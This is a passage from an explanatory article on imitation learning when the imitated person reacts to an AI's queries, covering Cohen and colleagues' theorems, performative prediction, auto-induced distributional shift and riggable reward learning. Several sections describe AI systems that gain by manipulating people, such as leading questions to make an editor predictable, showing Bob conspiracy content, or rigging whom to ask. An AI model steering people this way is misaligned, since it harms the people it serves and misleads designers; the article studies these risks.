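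The imitator can't tell from her replies alone whether an unusually strict letter reflects her real policy, a rule she wants the assistant to follow, an exaggerated lesson or a show for her publisher. Her earlier mail can show that she has become stricter, but not why. The assistant could ask her why, but the question would be another probe, and she may not know the reason herself.

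## What happens to an imitator's guarantees when the demonstrator reacts to queries?

Under certain assumptions, researchers can prove that an imitator will behave much as its demonstrator would have. Most such proofs, including the one for DAgger, assume that the task can restart after a mistake. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove guarantees for tasks that can't restart, such as an editor's relationship with an author. Two of their five main theorems require a demonstrator who doesn't react to the pattern of past queries. The other three allow the demonstrator to react, but their guarantees then apply to the demonstrator as changed by the queries.

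### How the algorithm decides when to ask

At each step a situation arises, and either the imitator or the demonstrator acts. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every action she might take, based on everything that has happened so far, and each has a starting weight that reflects how plausible it seems. The algorithm then works as follows:

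1. When the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her action, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It learns nothing about her from its own actions.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
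3. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator queries the demonstrator, and she acts instead.

Suppose the editor's assistant has two models in its top set. For a request for more time, the first model gives a 90% chance that the editor grants it and the second gives 80%. The assistant then grants the request with probability 80%, refuses it with probability 10% and asks her with probability 10%. If the second model gave only a 10% chance, the assistant would grant with probability 10%, refuse with probability 10% and ask with probability 80%.

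Cohen and colleagues try the algorithm on a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² (about half a million) possible models. Clients leave if the recommendations show clearly that someone is using the wrong probabilities. No client left in any of the 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and the imitator made about 487 queries per run on average. It queried on 1.5% of the steps but about 4% of the requests, because on most steps no client wanted a restaurant.

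The imitator was very cautious, since α was 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps of one run, one wrong model was still in the top set, although the odds against it were about four million to one. That model gave one recommendation a probability of 0.11 instead of the correct 0.22, so the imitator used 0.11. The demonstrator was a program with fixed probabilities, so the queries could not change its behavior.

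### The five theorems

All five theorems assume that one of the models on the list describes the demonstrator correctly.

| Theorem | Result | Needs a demonstrator who ignores past queries? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chance of a query shrinks towards zero | No |
| 2 | The correct model very probably stays in the top set forever | No |
| 3 | If it stays, the imitator's probabilities for its own actions approach the demonstrator's | No |
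| 4 | If it stays, the whole course of events remains close to what it would have been with the demonstrator acting alone | Yes |
| 5 | If it stays, events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting alone remain unlikely | Yes |

Theorem 1 bounds the expected sum, over all steps, of the cube of the query probability. This sum must be finite, but the number of queries can still be infinite. For example, if the probability of a query at step t were t^(−0.4), the sum of the cubes would be finite, while the number of queries would grow roughly in proportion to t^0.6. The share of steps with a query would still fall towards zero.

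The limit is |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the correct model's starting weight. For the travel agency, with equal starting weights, this is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator made 487 queries, so the theorem is far too loose to be useful over a few thousand steps. Theorem 2 gives a much tighter bound. The chance that the correct model ever leaves the top set is at most α/w, which is about one in 190 million for the travel agency.

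Theorem 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare two whole histories, one with the imitator in charge and one with the demonstrator acting alone. Over t steps the divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3), so its per-step average tends to zero. Theorem 5 matters most for safety, because designers care more about particular disasters than about average resemblance. It gives an upper bound on an event's probability under the imitator, which falls towards zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, though much more slowly.

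Both results depend on one inequality. As long as the correct model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. If it queries her with probability θ, her own choices add θ times her probability of taking that action, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she were acting.

In the example where the assistant asks with probability 80%, suppose the first model is correct, so the editor would refuse 10% of the time. The assistant refuses by itself with probability 10%, and the editor refuses after a query with probability 0.8 × 10% = 8%. The total is 18%, which is 1.8 times the editor's own rate. As the assistant asks less often, this factor approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues multiply the factors for all the steps to compare entire sequences of events.

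### The fairness condition

Theorems 4 and 5 require both the demonstrator and the environment to be fair. Under Definition 11, a demonstrator is fair if her behaviour does not depend on the query record, which lists whether she or the imitator chose each past action. The environment is fair if its response to an action does not depend on this record either.

The environment would be unfair if an author replied more coldly after learning that software had written the editor's letter. Cohen and colleagues remark that imitation has no clear purpose if the world treats identical actions differently depending on who chose them. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's online post about the paper, pointed out that a user taking an action and an AI system taking the same action are physically different events.

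A fair demonstrator can still change a great deal. She can learn from experience, lose patience with a particular author or become more generous after a good year, as long as the letters and replies account for the change. But her behavior can't depend on who wrote the replies. Suppose two histories contain exactly the same letters and replies, but the editor wrote every reply in the first and the assistant wrote nine out of ten in the second. A fair editor would respond to the next letter in the same way after either history. A real editor might not, because she might be tired after the first or out of touch with her authors after the second.

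Even a modest reaction can break the guarantee in Theorem 5. Suppose the editor never insults an author when she handles all her own mail, but 5% of her answers are insulting when the assistant handles most of it and interrupts her for help. If she were fair, the theorem would imply that the chance of an insult is also zero with the assistant in charge. But after 20 interruptions, the chance that she has insulted at least one author is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This can happen even if the assistant makes no errors, because the editor writes the insults herself.

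The proof fails at the step where Cohen and colleagues swap one query record for another, which they can do only if the record makes no difference to the editor. They need the swap to reach a conclusion about the editor acting alone. The inequality still holds if we compare the assistant with the editor as she is after this exact pattern of queries.

Fairness is also weaker than the absence of all measurement reactivity. A demonstrator who acts without any imitator present and one whom the imitator queries at every step are mathematically the same, since the demonstrator chooses every action in both cases. So an editor who writes more politely because an assistant is reading her mail is fair if she does so equally however often it queries her. Theorems 4 and 5 hold for her, but they compare the imitator with the editor under observation, not the unprobed person.

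### What survives if she reacts

The first three theorems don't need fairness because a model on the list can take the query record into account. In one model, the editor might grant 60% of requests whatever happens, while in another, the rate might rise by 0.2 percentage points with each query. If one of the models describes her reaction correctly, the imitator's predictions will approach the true probability of her next action.

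That probability depends on all the queries so far. If they have moved the editor from granting 60% of requests to granting 80%, as in the earlier example, an assistant that predicts 80% satisfies Theorem 3 perfectly, though it matches only the probed editor. (Whether an imitator would gain by causing such a change is a separate question.)

If no model on the list describes her reaction, none of the five theorems applies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is unrealistic in many settings, and hope that a good approximation would be enough. The failure could be hard to notice. If every model describes an unchanging editor, the top set may eventually settle on one that matches her average behaviour. The assistant would then stop asking because its top models made the same predictions, even though all the models were wrong.

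Adding reactive models weakens the guarantees. If designers replace each model with ten equally weighted versions that differ in how the editor reacts to queries, the correct model's starting weight, w, falls to a tenth of what it was. The bound in Theorem 1 contains both 1/w and α⁻³, and α has to be smaller than w, so the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w and becomes 10,000 times as large in this example.

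In the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a case in which the number of queries would have to grow in proportion to 1/w. There are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On every decision, some wrong model disagrees with the correct one, and the imitator can't tell in advance which is right, so it has to query on all N decisions. Cohen accepted the argument but thought the case far-fetched, because one real observation is usually evidence against a large share of the models at once.

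Cohen's reply is reasonable for ordinary differences between people, but less reassuring for models that differ only in how the demonstrator reacts to queries. A model with a fixed rate of 60% and one that adds 0.2 percentage points to that rate with each query differ by less than 2 points on the tenth answer, so the early answers hardly help distinguish them.

Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a run of consecutive queries, which should raise the correct model's weight before the imitator begins to act. But if the demonstrator reacts to queries, this run probes her heavily at the outset and can't show what causes any change in her. She answers at every step of the run, so a model in which each query changes her makes the same predictions as one in which she changes at the same rate whether or not she is queried.

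Another participant in the discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched an algorithm that needs fewer queries. It assumes that replacing a safe behaviour with a query to the user is also safe, which Kosoy said "can and should be questioned". Measurement reactivity is one reason to question it. Not asking has dangers too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trial and error works only if no mistake is irreparable, and argues that high-stakes systems need a supervisor they can ask.

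*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) later proposed using the cautious imitator to keep a more capable, reward-seeking agent close to a trusted person's behaviour. An ordinary probabilistic imitator leaves some probability on actions the person would never take, because it can't rule them out in unfamiliar situations, and the agent can exploit this. The cautious imitator gives such actions no probability, as long as the correct model is in its top set. If queries change the person, though, the agent will stay close to the changed person. The method also requires too much computation for realistic problems, and how to approximate it was still an open question when the paper was written.

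### Questions the theory leaves out

In this theory, a query means only that the demonstrator chooses the next action in a real situation that has already arisen. The theory fits the case where the assistant forwards a letter and the editor answers it. For that step, the query record shows only whether the editor or the assistant acted.

Most of the probes in the earlier sections don't fit this description. If the assistant asks "Do you think of yourself as patient?", the answer is not an action in the editor's correspondence. If it shows her a hostile review to see how she reacts, it chooses what she observes, but in the theory observations come from the environment. The record also has no place for a question about an invented request, or about what she should have written three letters ago.

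The record therefore can't represent a question's wording, its place among other questions, a number it mentions or a false claim it contains. A demonstrator could meet the fairness condition exactly and still change her mind after a leading question. An extension of the theory could let the imitator choose some of the observations, but its proofs would need an assumption about how those choices affect the demonstrator.

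### How a small drift affects an estimate

The theorems concern the long run, and a simpler calculation gives a better idea of what a reaction might do over a hundred questions. Let the editor initially say "yes" to 60% of a certain kind of request, and let each answer make her slightly more generous. The probability that answer k is "yes" is then

pₖ = 0.60 + 0.002(k − 1)

The assistant wants to know the original 0.60. It assumes that she doesn't change and takes the average of n answers. This produces two kinds of error. The random error shrinks as answers accumulate, with a variance of 0.24/n if we hold the variance of a single answer at 0.24, its value at the start. The error from her drift grows, because the average of the first n probabilities is 0.60 + 0.001(n − 1). The typical size of the total error, known as the root-mean-square error, is

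√(0.24/n + [0.001(n − 1)]²)

The table also gives the error for an assistant that allows for drift. It fits a straight line to the answers and uses the line's value at the first answer as its estimate.

| Answers | Error from drift in the average | Total error of the average | Total error of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.155 | 0.288 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.085 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.097 |
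| 200 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

The simple average is most accurate after about 50 answers and then gets worse. The assistant would not detect this, because its calculation includes only the random error, which keeps falling. After 100 answers, it would report a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10 around an average of about 0.70. That range would contain the true 0.60 slightly less than half the time. A calculation of expected information gain that assumes an unchanging editor has the same weakness.

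The average of 70% describes the editor as she was about halfway through the questioning. By the hundredth answer she says "yes" about 80% of the time, so the estimate is as far from her current behaviour as from her original behaviour.

Fitting a line removes the error from drift, but the assistant then has to estimate two numbers from the same answers, which roughly doubles the random error in long runs. The line does worse than the simple average until about 90 answers, and it needs 132 to beat the average's best result, which the average reaches at 50. The extra questions that improve the estimate of the original editor also keep changing the editor, who by then says "yes" about 86% of the time.

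Given the rate of drift, the assistant could subtract the drift from the average, leaving an error of only 0.049 after 100 answers. But it would have to estimate the rate from data other than these answers, such as earlier studies of similar people, whose reactions might differ from hers.

The line also works only because the drift in this example is linear. If the first question had changed her abruptly before she answered it, every answer would come from after the change, and no curve fitted to them could recover her earlier behaviour. If the assistant asked one question a day, it could not tell whether the questions were changing her or she would have changed anyway.

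### Demonstrators whose behaviour changes over time

Most imitation systems don't account for such changes in the demonstrator. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), the field concentrates on stationary agents, which choose actions based only on the current situation, regardless of time. Some researchers have studied demonstrators who change, mostly ones who are still learning the task.

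Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, consider a demonstrator who improves while the imitator learns, such as someone getting used to a robot's controls. They measure the imitator against the final version of the demonstrator, although most of its labels came from earlier versions. Their main theorem limits the imitator's regret, which is how much worse it does in total than the best fixed policy would have done. The limit is the usual regret for learning from the labels as they came, plus an extra term proportional to the sum of the differences between the early labels and those the final demonstrator would have given. If the demonstrator's labels converge, the extra term per round shrinks to zero.

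Suppose the editor first gives late authors 10 extra days and gradually settles on 14. Her first answer is 4 days below the final figure, and the gap halves each round. Over 100 rounds, these gaps add up to 8 days, or 0.08 days per round. The differences from her original answer are 0, 2, 3, 3.5 days and so on, which add up to 392 days, or 3.92 days per round.

The extra loss therefore disappears only if the target is the editor as she is at the end. This suits someone learning to steer a robot, since her last demonstrations are probably her best. But if the questions moved the editor from 10 days to 14, they have affected her last answers most. The theorem also gives no protection if she never settles. The supervisor in the experiments was a program that improved with experience, so the results aren't evidence about people who answer questions.

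A changing demonstrator can reveal more than a stable one. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe two buttons that produce apples or bananas. If each button is equally likely to produce either fruit, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A beginner who doesn't know it will tend to press the same button again after getting a fruit she likes and switch after getting one she doesn't, so her second choice is evidence of her taste.

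The observer needs to know that the demonstrator is learning. Giles and Chan simulated demonstrators in a small grid world with 25 possible sets of preferences, so a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that wrongly treated a learning demonstrator as stationary gave the correct preferences a probability barely above 4%. Treating a stationary demonstrator as learning was about as harmful. But when the demonstrator was learning, an observer that allowed for this usually did well even if it was wrong about some details of how she learned, which suggests that a rough model of change is much better than none.

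A rough model of reactivity might be similarly useful, but the two problems differ. Giles and Chan's demonstrators have fixed preferences and change only because they learn how the world works, so each change is further evidence about those preferences. If a question changes what the editor wants, the observer can't infer a single fixed preference from all her answers. The observer would need to model her preferences before the question and how the question changed them separately.

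*Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) comes closer to such a model. Its method reconstructs how a person's decisions changed in response to her experience. The paper applies it to decisions about whether to accept livers offered for transplant. A neural network keeps a summary of past cases, decisions and outcomes to represent the person's memory. From this summary and the current case, it estimates how much benefit she expected from accepting. A designer could try adding the imitator's questions to that history, so the model could learn how each one affected her.

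The method assumes that the observer sees all the information the person had, and that the person chooses whatever she believes will give the best outcome. The researchers say nobody can generally check these assumptions. The first may be false for the editor's assistant because it doesn't hear her telephone calls. The second may be false if, as described earlier, she refuses harmless requests to teach the assistant a rule. The model could wrongly infer from those refusals that her beliefs about what is best for her authors have changed.

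## Would an imitator scored on accuracy gain by changing the person?

Suppose the editor grants 60 of every 100 requests for more time, and the assistant can't tell which ones. Its best strategy is to always predict "grant", which is right 60% of the time. If one of its questions then leads her to grant 90 of every 100, the same strategy is right 90% of the time, although the assistant has learned nothing about her. Its accuracy would rise just as much if the question led her to refuse 90 of every 100, because the assistant could then always predict "refuse".

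Scores based on probabilities have the same weakness. An assistant that correctly gives each request a 60% chance has an average logarithmic loss of 0.97 bits. If she changes and the assistant correctly gives a 90% chance, the loss falls to 0.47 bits.

Dividing the assistant's accuracy by the editor's own consistency can reduce what it gains by changing her. If she decides each request independently, two of her decisions match 52% of the time before the change and 82% after it. The ratio then falls from 0.60/0.52 = 1.15 to 0.90/0.82 = 1.10, so the assistant gains nothing. But if the designers keep dividing by the old 52%, the ratio rises to 0.90/0.52 = 1.73.

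A probe can also raise accuracy by informing the assistant. Suppose the assistant asks the editor what she looks for in a request, and her answer lets it predict 75 of 100 decisions correctly. Suppose instead that it asks, "You'd want to be fair to an author who has had a difficult year, wouldn't you?", and she becomes more generous.

| | Correct on 100 old requests | Correct on 100 new requests |
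|---|---|---|
| Before any probe | 60 | 60 |
| After asking what she looks for | 75 | 75 |
| After the leading question | 60 | 90 |

When the assistant learns more about the editor, it gets better at predicting what she did before the probe as well as after it. If accuracy rises only on new requests, the editor has changed. A single probe can both teach the assistant about the editor and change her.

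Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same two routes for a news recommender. It can get better at predicting clicks, or it can change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call a change that a system causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted. The editor might be glad of a question that helped her settle on a clear policy, even though it also made her more predictable.

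### Which kinds of training reward changing her?

In supervised learning on fixed data, the assistant trains on replies the editor has already sent. It can't change those replies, so it can raise its score only by predicting them better.

An assistant that picks each question for its immediate information gain has little reason to ask the leading question. Nearly any editor would say yes, so the assistant would learn almost nothing from her answer about what kind of editor she is. The question might still change her if the assistant asked it for some other reason, but the assistant would not be rewarded for the change.

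This protection depends on whose behaviour the assistant is trying to learn. Suppose she is equally likely to be lenient or strict, and a persuasive message would leave her lenient with probability 0.9, whichever she was before. The message reveals nothing about the earlier editor, so the information gain about her is zero. But uncertainty about the editor as she is now falls from 1 bit to 0.47. That is a gain of 0.53 bits, the same as from the honest question about a second extension in the earlier example. Designers who let the assistant model her reactions, and reward it for being sure about her present state, would therefore reward persuasion as much as inquiry. (Shu and colleagues' reward for provoking new behaviour has a similar gap.)

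Reinforcement learning on later accuracy directly rewards the assistant for changing the person. If it earns a point for each correct prediction about the next 100 requests, it earns 75 points by asking what she looks for and 90 by asking the leading question.

| Training | What earns credit | Does changing her help? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on fixed data | Matching replies she has already sent | No |
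| Immediate information about the editor before the question | Less uncertainty about how she was | No |
| Immediate information about the editor after the question | Less uncertainty about how she is now | Yes |
| Reinforcement on later accuracy | Matching what she does afterwards | Yes |

An assistant trained on later accuracy can also gain by keeping her the same. If it already predicts her policy on deadlines well, a question that might make her rethink the policy could lower its score, so it would do better to avoid the subject.

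### Simulated learners that changed their own data

A learner may not discover that changing the person is rewarded. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and they built two very simple tests to see when this happens.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable on the next step and easier to predict. The program can thus accept a larger error now to make later errors smaller. In the other test, a program plays against its own previous choice and can either cooperate or defect. Defecting earns an extra half point immediately but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers told the program to count only the immediate reward, so it should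 always defect.

Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These learners often failed, especially in large populations. No single learner had to plan ahead, because those that happened to make their own future easier scored better and the method copied them.

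Q-learning, another common method, also counted only immediate rewards, but it failed the cooperation test in three of five runs without any such copying. A program that cooperates in one round usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards and can look better than it is. Telling an assistant to consider only the current question may therefore not be enough to hide the incentive.

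Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones. Recommenders that went through population-based training became accurate faster than ordinary ones, and their users' interests drifted further. Above 60% accuracy, these recommenders also caused more drift than equally accurate ordinary ones. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result concerns how training can amplify it and is not evidence about real readers.

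They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had made. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Developers can recreate the problem without population-based training. If a company tries twenty versions of an assistant, keeps the one that best predicts its users after a month, and repeats this with variations on that version, it is selecting in much the same way. A version whose questions happen to make users more alike has an advantage, even if the company trained every version only on fixed data.

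### Forecasts that affect what they forecast

A prediction can act as a probe if the person sees it. Researchers call this performative prediction. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that invalidated it. Later scholars showed that a forecast can still match the outcome it causes if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

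Suppose the editor would grant 60% of requests if she saw no forecast. The assistant shows her its forecast of how often she will grant them, and each percentage point above 50% raises her rate by half a point. A forecast of 60% leads her to grant 65%. The assistant retrains and forecasts 65%, which leads her to grant 67.5%, and so on until both figures settle at 70%. The forecast is then exactly right, and no other forecast would fit her current decisions better. Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable. Her rate has risen by ten points, although each update only fitted the forecast to her latest behaviour.

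If each extra point in the forecast instead raised her rate by a full point, the figures would rise from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and finally 100%. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises the general result that repeated retraining settles on one stable model if people react weakly enough and some other conditions hold, but can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing.

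A learner that counted the effects of its own forecasts would choose a less honest forecast when that scored better by making the demonstrator's behavior more uniform. With the weaker reaction, the stable 70% forecast has an average squared error of 0.21. If the assistant instead announced that she was certain to grant every request, she would grant 85% of them, and the error would fall to 0.15.

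*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however people react to them. But such predictions may have the largest possible error. In the paper's extreme example, the chance of an event always stays within one percentage point of the forecast, slightly above it for forecasts up to 50% and slightly below it for higher ones. Forecasts that hover around 50% match the event's frequency almost perfectly, but their squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example, while a forecast of 0% or 100% has an error of 0.01.

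Perdomo concludes that good predictors should steer outcomes, which makes sense when the aim is to prevent illness or poverty. An imitator's job is to copy, so steering is usually a failure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its goal as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they induce. An imitator could meet that goal perfectly and still misrepresent the person as they would be without probing.

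*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. This seems too strong, since a forecast that the editor never sees and nobody acts on can't affect her. Some forecasts also defeat themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam. If the editor disliked being predictable and tended to do the opposite of any forecast she saw, an assistant scored on accuracy would gain by hiding its forecasts.

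### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In the box-choosing experiment described earlier, from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, accuracy rose in this way with real people. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The system predicted "only Box B" in every round for 100 participants and "both" in every round for the other 101.

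Across the two groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The whole increase came from the second group, 69.4% of whom took both boxes in the final round. Participants' estimates of the predictions' accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout.

Ordinary learning about the payoffs is a simpler explanation for much of this pattern, which the researchers describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Taking both boxes paid $1 more whatever the system had predicted, so people who found Box B empty round after round may have learned to take the certain dollar. If people had been conforming to the predictions, the other group should have moved towards taking only Box B, and it did not. The study also had no group playing repeatedly against a random device, so it can't separate the effect of an AI system's prediction from this kind of learning.

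The rise in accuracy would mislead an imitator's designers under either explanation. But nobody had trained the system to raise its accuracy, so the experiment does not show a system learning to exploit people's reactions.

### When a system can influence what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn their goal from people while already pursuing it. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 point to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the most points will ask the mother, to make sure the answer is "banker".

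Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's actions can shift the expected result of the process. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the result depends only on facts outside the learner's control, as when both parents are sure to give the same answer. In a small simulated world, a learner with a riggable process went to ask the mother even when it already knew her answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went directly to the banker's money.

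An imitator scored on later behaviour is in a similar position, because its questions help determine the answers it will have to match. The questions could make people easier to predict even if a check found no change in their average behaviour. Suppose many editors each grant half of all requests. For each editor, the assistant tosses a coin and, depending on the result, talks her into always granting requests or always refusing them. The editors as a group still grant about half of all requests, but the assistant can now predict every decision.

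Armstrong and colleagues propose making the learner's target depend on something it can't affect, such as the goal a person would have written down if nobody had switched the system on. The equivalent for an imitator is to score it against the replies the person would have sent without its questions. It would then gain nothing by changing the person, but its designers would have to estimate those replies.

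Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that an AI system's best policy can depend on which version of a person judges it. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first, which loses the system 100 points, but the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further item then earns 100 points. If the system counts Bob's reactions as they happen, showing him the material is the best policy whenever there are more than two steps.

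Judging everything by Bob's original views would prevent this. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the system would keep showing him conspiracy material and might make it harder for him to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which version of a person's views to judge by. Each either encourages influence that people would not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

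A copy of the unprobed editor has a similar limitation, because it would preserve habits that she may later regret. But an assistant scored against her old mail gains nothing by changing her or by keeping her as she was, because her old replies stay the same whatever she does next.

### The argument that an imitator has no reason to influence anyone

One of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer is that good prediction may require an inner process that decides what the imitator should attend to, and that this process might seize control of the outside world to make its predictions more accurate. They reply as follows:

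1. To pursue its aim, the process needs a model of what its choices do.
2. In a simple model, its choices affect only the computation that produces the prediction. In a more complicated one, they also affect the outside world.
3. Its choices have never had a visible effect on the outside world before that computation finished, so the simple model explains everything it has observed.
4. A good learner prefers the simpler of two models that explain its observations equally well, so the process will not see its choices as a way to influence people.

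This argument is strong for an assistant trained only on the editor's old mail. The assistant's predictions during training never reach her, and nothing that happens after a prediction affects whether it was right.

An assistant that chooses probes is different because its question reaches the editor and her answer comes back as data. The third step may still hold if read literally, since she sees the question only after the computation that chose it has finished. But earlier questions now affect her later decisions. If she grants more extensions after questions about fairness, an accurate model of her has to include that effect, so a model in which the assistant's choices never affect the outside world no longer explains the data.

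Knowing that its questions change the editor doesn't give the assistant a reason to use them to change her. If training rewards only the current prediction, or information about the editor as she was before the question, the assistant may have no use for the effect. Reinforcement on later accuracy gives it one. Cohen and Hutter's inner process can ignore whatever happens after its prediction because those events are irrelevant to its aim, unlike a process that is rewarded for next month's predictions.

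Their broader point, that a good imitator would be easy to tell apart from something that wiped out humanity, also applies less directly here. It covers the part of the assistant that answers as the editor would, but not the part that selects questions, which doesn't copy anyone. If the designers train that second part for later accuracy, it belongs with the long-term planning agents that Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous when capable enough. An email assistant that nudges an editor towards uniform replies is very far from that danger, but their argument does not show that it has no incentive to nudge her.

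### Has a deployed imitator done this?

None of the studies described here shows a deployed imitator changing its demonstrator to raise its own accuracy. The learners that exploited such an incentive were small simulations, and Bob is a thought experiment. In the digital-twin studies, the interviewers worked from fixed questions or written instructions, and the researchers did not use the twins' accuracy to train them.

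Deployed predictions can affect outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates influence what houses sell for. This influence comes from publishing the estimates, and it does not show that Zillow's system learned to move prices to make its estimates look better.

Questions ordinarily have small effects, which also limits what an assistant could learn from one person. To detect a shift from 50% to 53% reliably, a developer would need more than 4,000 decisions with the question and as many without it. One editor's mail probably wouldn't provide that many, but a company that trained a single questioning policy on the later behaviour of a million users could collect them in a day.

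## How can the effects of probing be measured and reduced?

A company with a million users could find out how much its assistant's questions change people by picking some users at random and never questioning them. Without such a group, it could not distinguish changes caused by the questions from other changes. French and Sutton describe ProActive, a trial of an exercise programme in which all three groups increased their activity by the equivalent of about 20 minutes' brisk walking a day. The researchers attributed this partly to their measurements, which included questionnaires, heart-rate monitors and a treadmill test, but they could not test this explanation because they had measured everyone.

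### Comparing people who got different questions, or none

AMADEUS-1, a Swedish trial of an email programme about students' drinking, included a group that the researchers did not contact until the follow-up. *In randomization we trust?*, by McCambridge and colleagues, reports that, compared with no contact, answering questions about drinking had very nearly the same effect as answering them and getting feedback. Without the no-contact group, the trial would have shown that feedback added little, but could not have measured the effect of the questions. The outcome was the students' own reports three months later, so even the no-contact group had to answer questions then. Developers of an email assistant could use sent mail instead, if both the users they question and those they don't let them read it.

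A split ballot compares two versions of a question, or two question orders, by giving each to a random half of the sample. Gallup's poll about Clinton and Gore used this method. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

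The effects of wording are often hard to foresee. Fowler (2004), in *More on the value of split ballots*, found that 71% of people said they had drunk at least 12 alcoholic drinks in some year, but only 53% said they had averaged more than one a month, which is nearly the same amount. Some people probably thought the monthly question required a drink every month. Adding examples of strenuous housework to a question raised the average number of days people reported doing it from 2.7 to 4.7, but adding examples of dentists to a question about dental visits made no difference. These figures are rough because fewer than 80 people answered each version.

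A split ballot shows that two versions of a question produce different answers, but not which answer is right or what people would have done if nobody had asked. Fowler recommends checking answers against a trusted outside measure where one exists. For the editor, that could be her sent mail. A split ballot gives each version to a different group, so developers can't run one on her alone, but they can test their wording on other editors first.

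### The Solomon four-group design

In many trials, researchers question people before and after giving them a treatment. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that separates the effect of the first questionnaire from the effect of the treatment. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the first questionnaire, the treatment, both or neither, and measure the outcome in all four groups.

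The invented figures below are for a test of a new feature that reminds editors about authors waiting for a reply. They show the share of authors who get an answer within a week.

| | With the feature | Without the feature | Effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned beforehand | 72% | 60% | +12 points |
| Not questioned | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| Effect of the questions | +2 points | +10 points | |

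The feature alone raises the share of authors whom editors answer within a week from 50% to 70%, and the questions alone raise it to 60%. If the two effects added up, editors who got both would answer 80%. They answer 72%, so the interaction between the questions and the feature is −8 percentage points.

A conventional trial would include only the top row. Researchers would subtract 60% from 72% and conclude that the feature adds 12 points, although it adds 20 for editors who weren't questioned. Subtracting the control group's result removes the effect of the questions only if that effect is the same in both groups. Here the questions add 10 points in the control group and 2 in the group with the feature. McCambridge and colleagues call this the additivity assumption, and argue that it is untenable in trials that try to change behaviour, because the measurements often work in the same way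 as the treatment. Random assignment doesn't help, because it makes the groups alike at the start, but they can still react differently afterwards.

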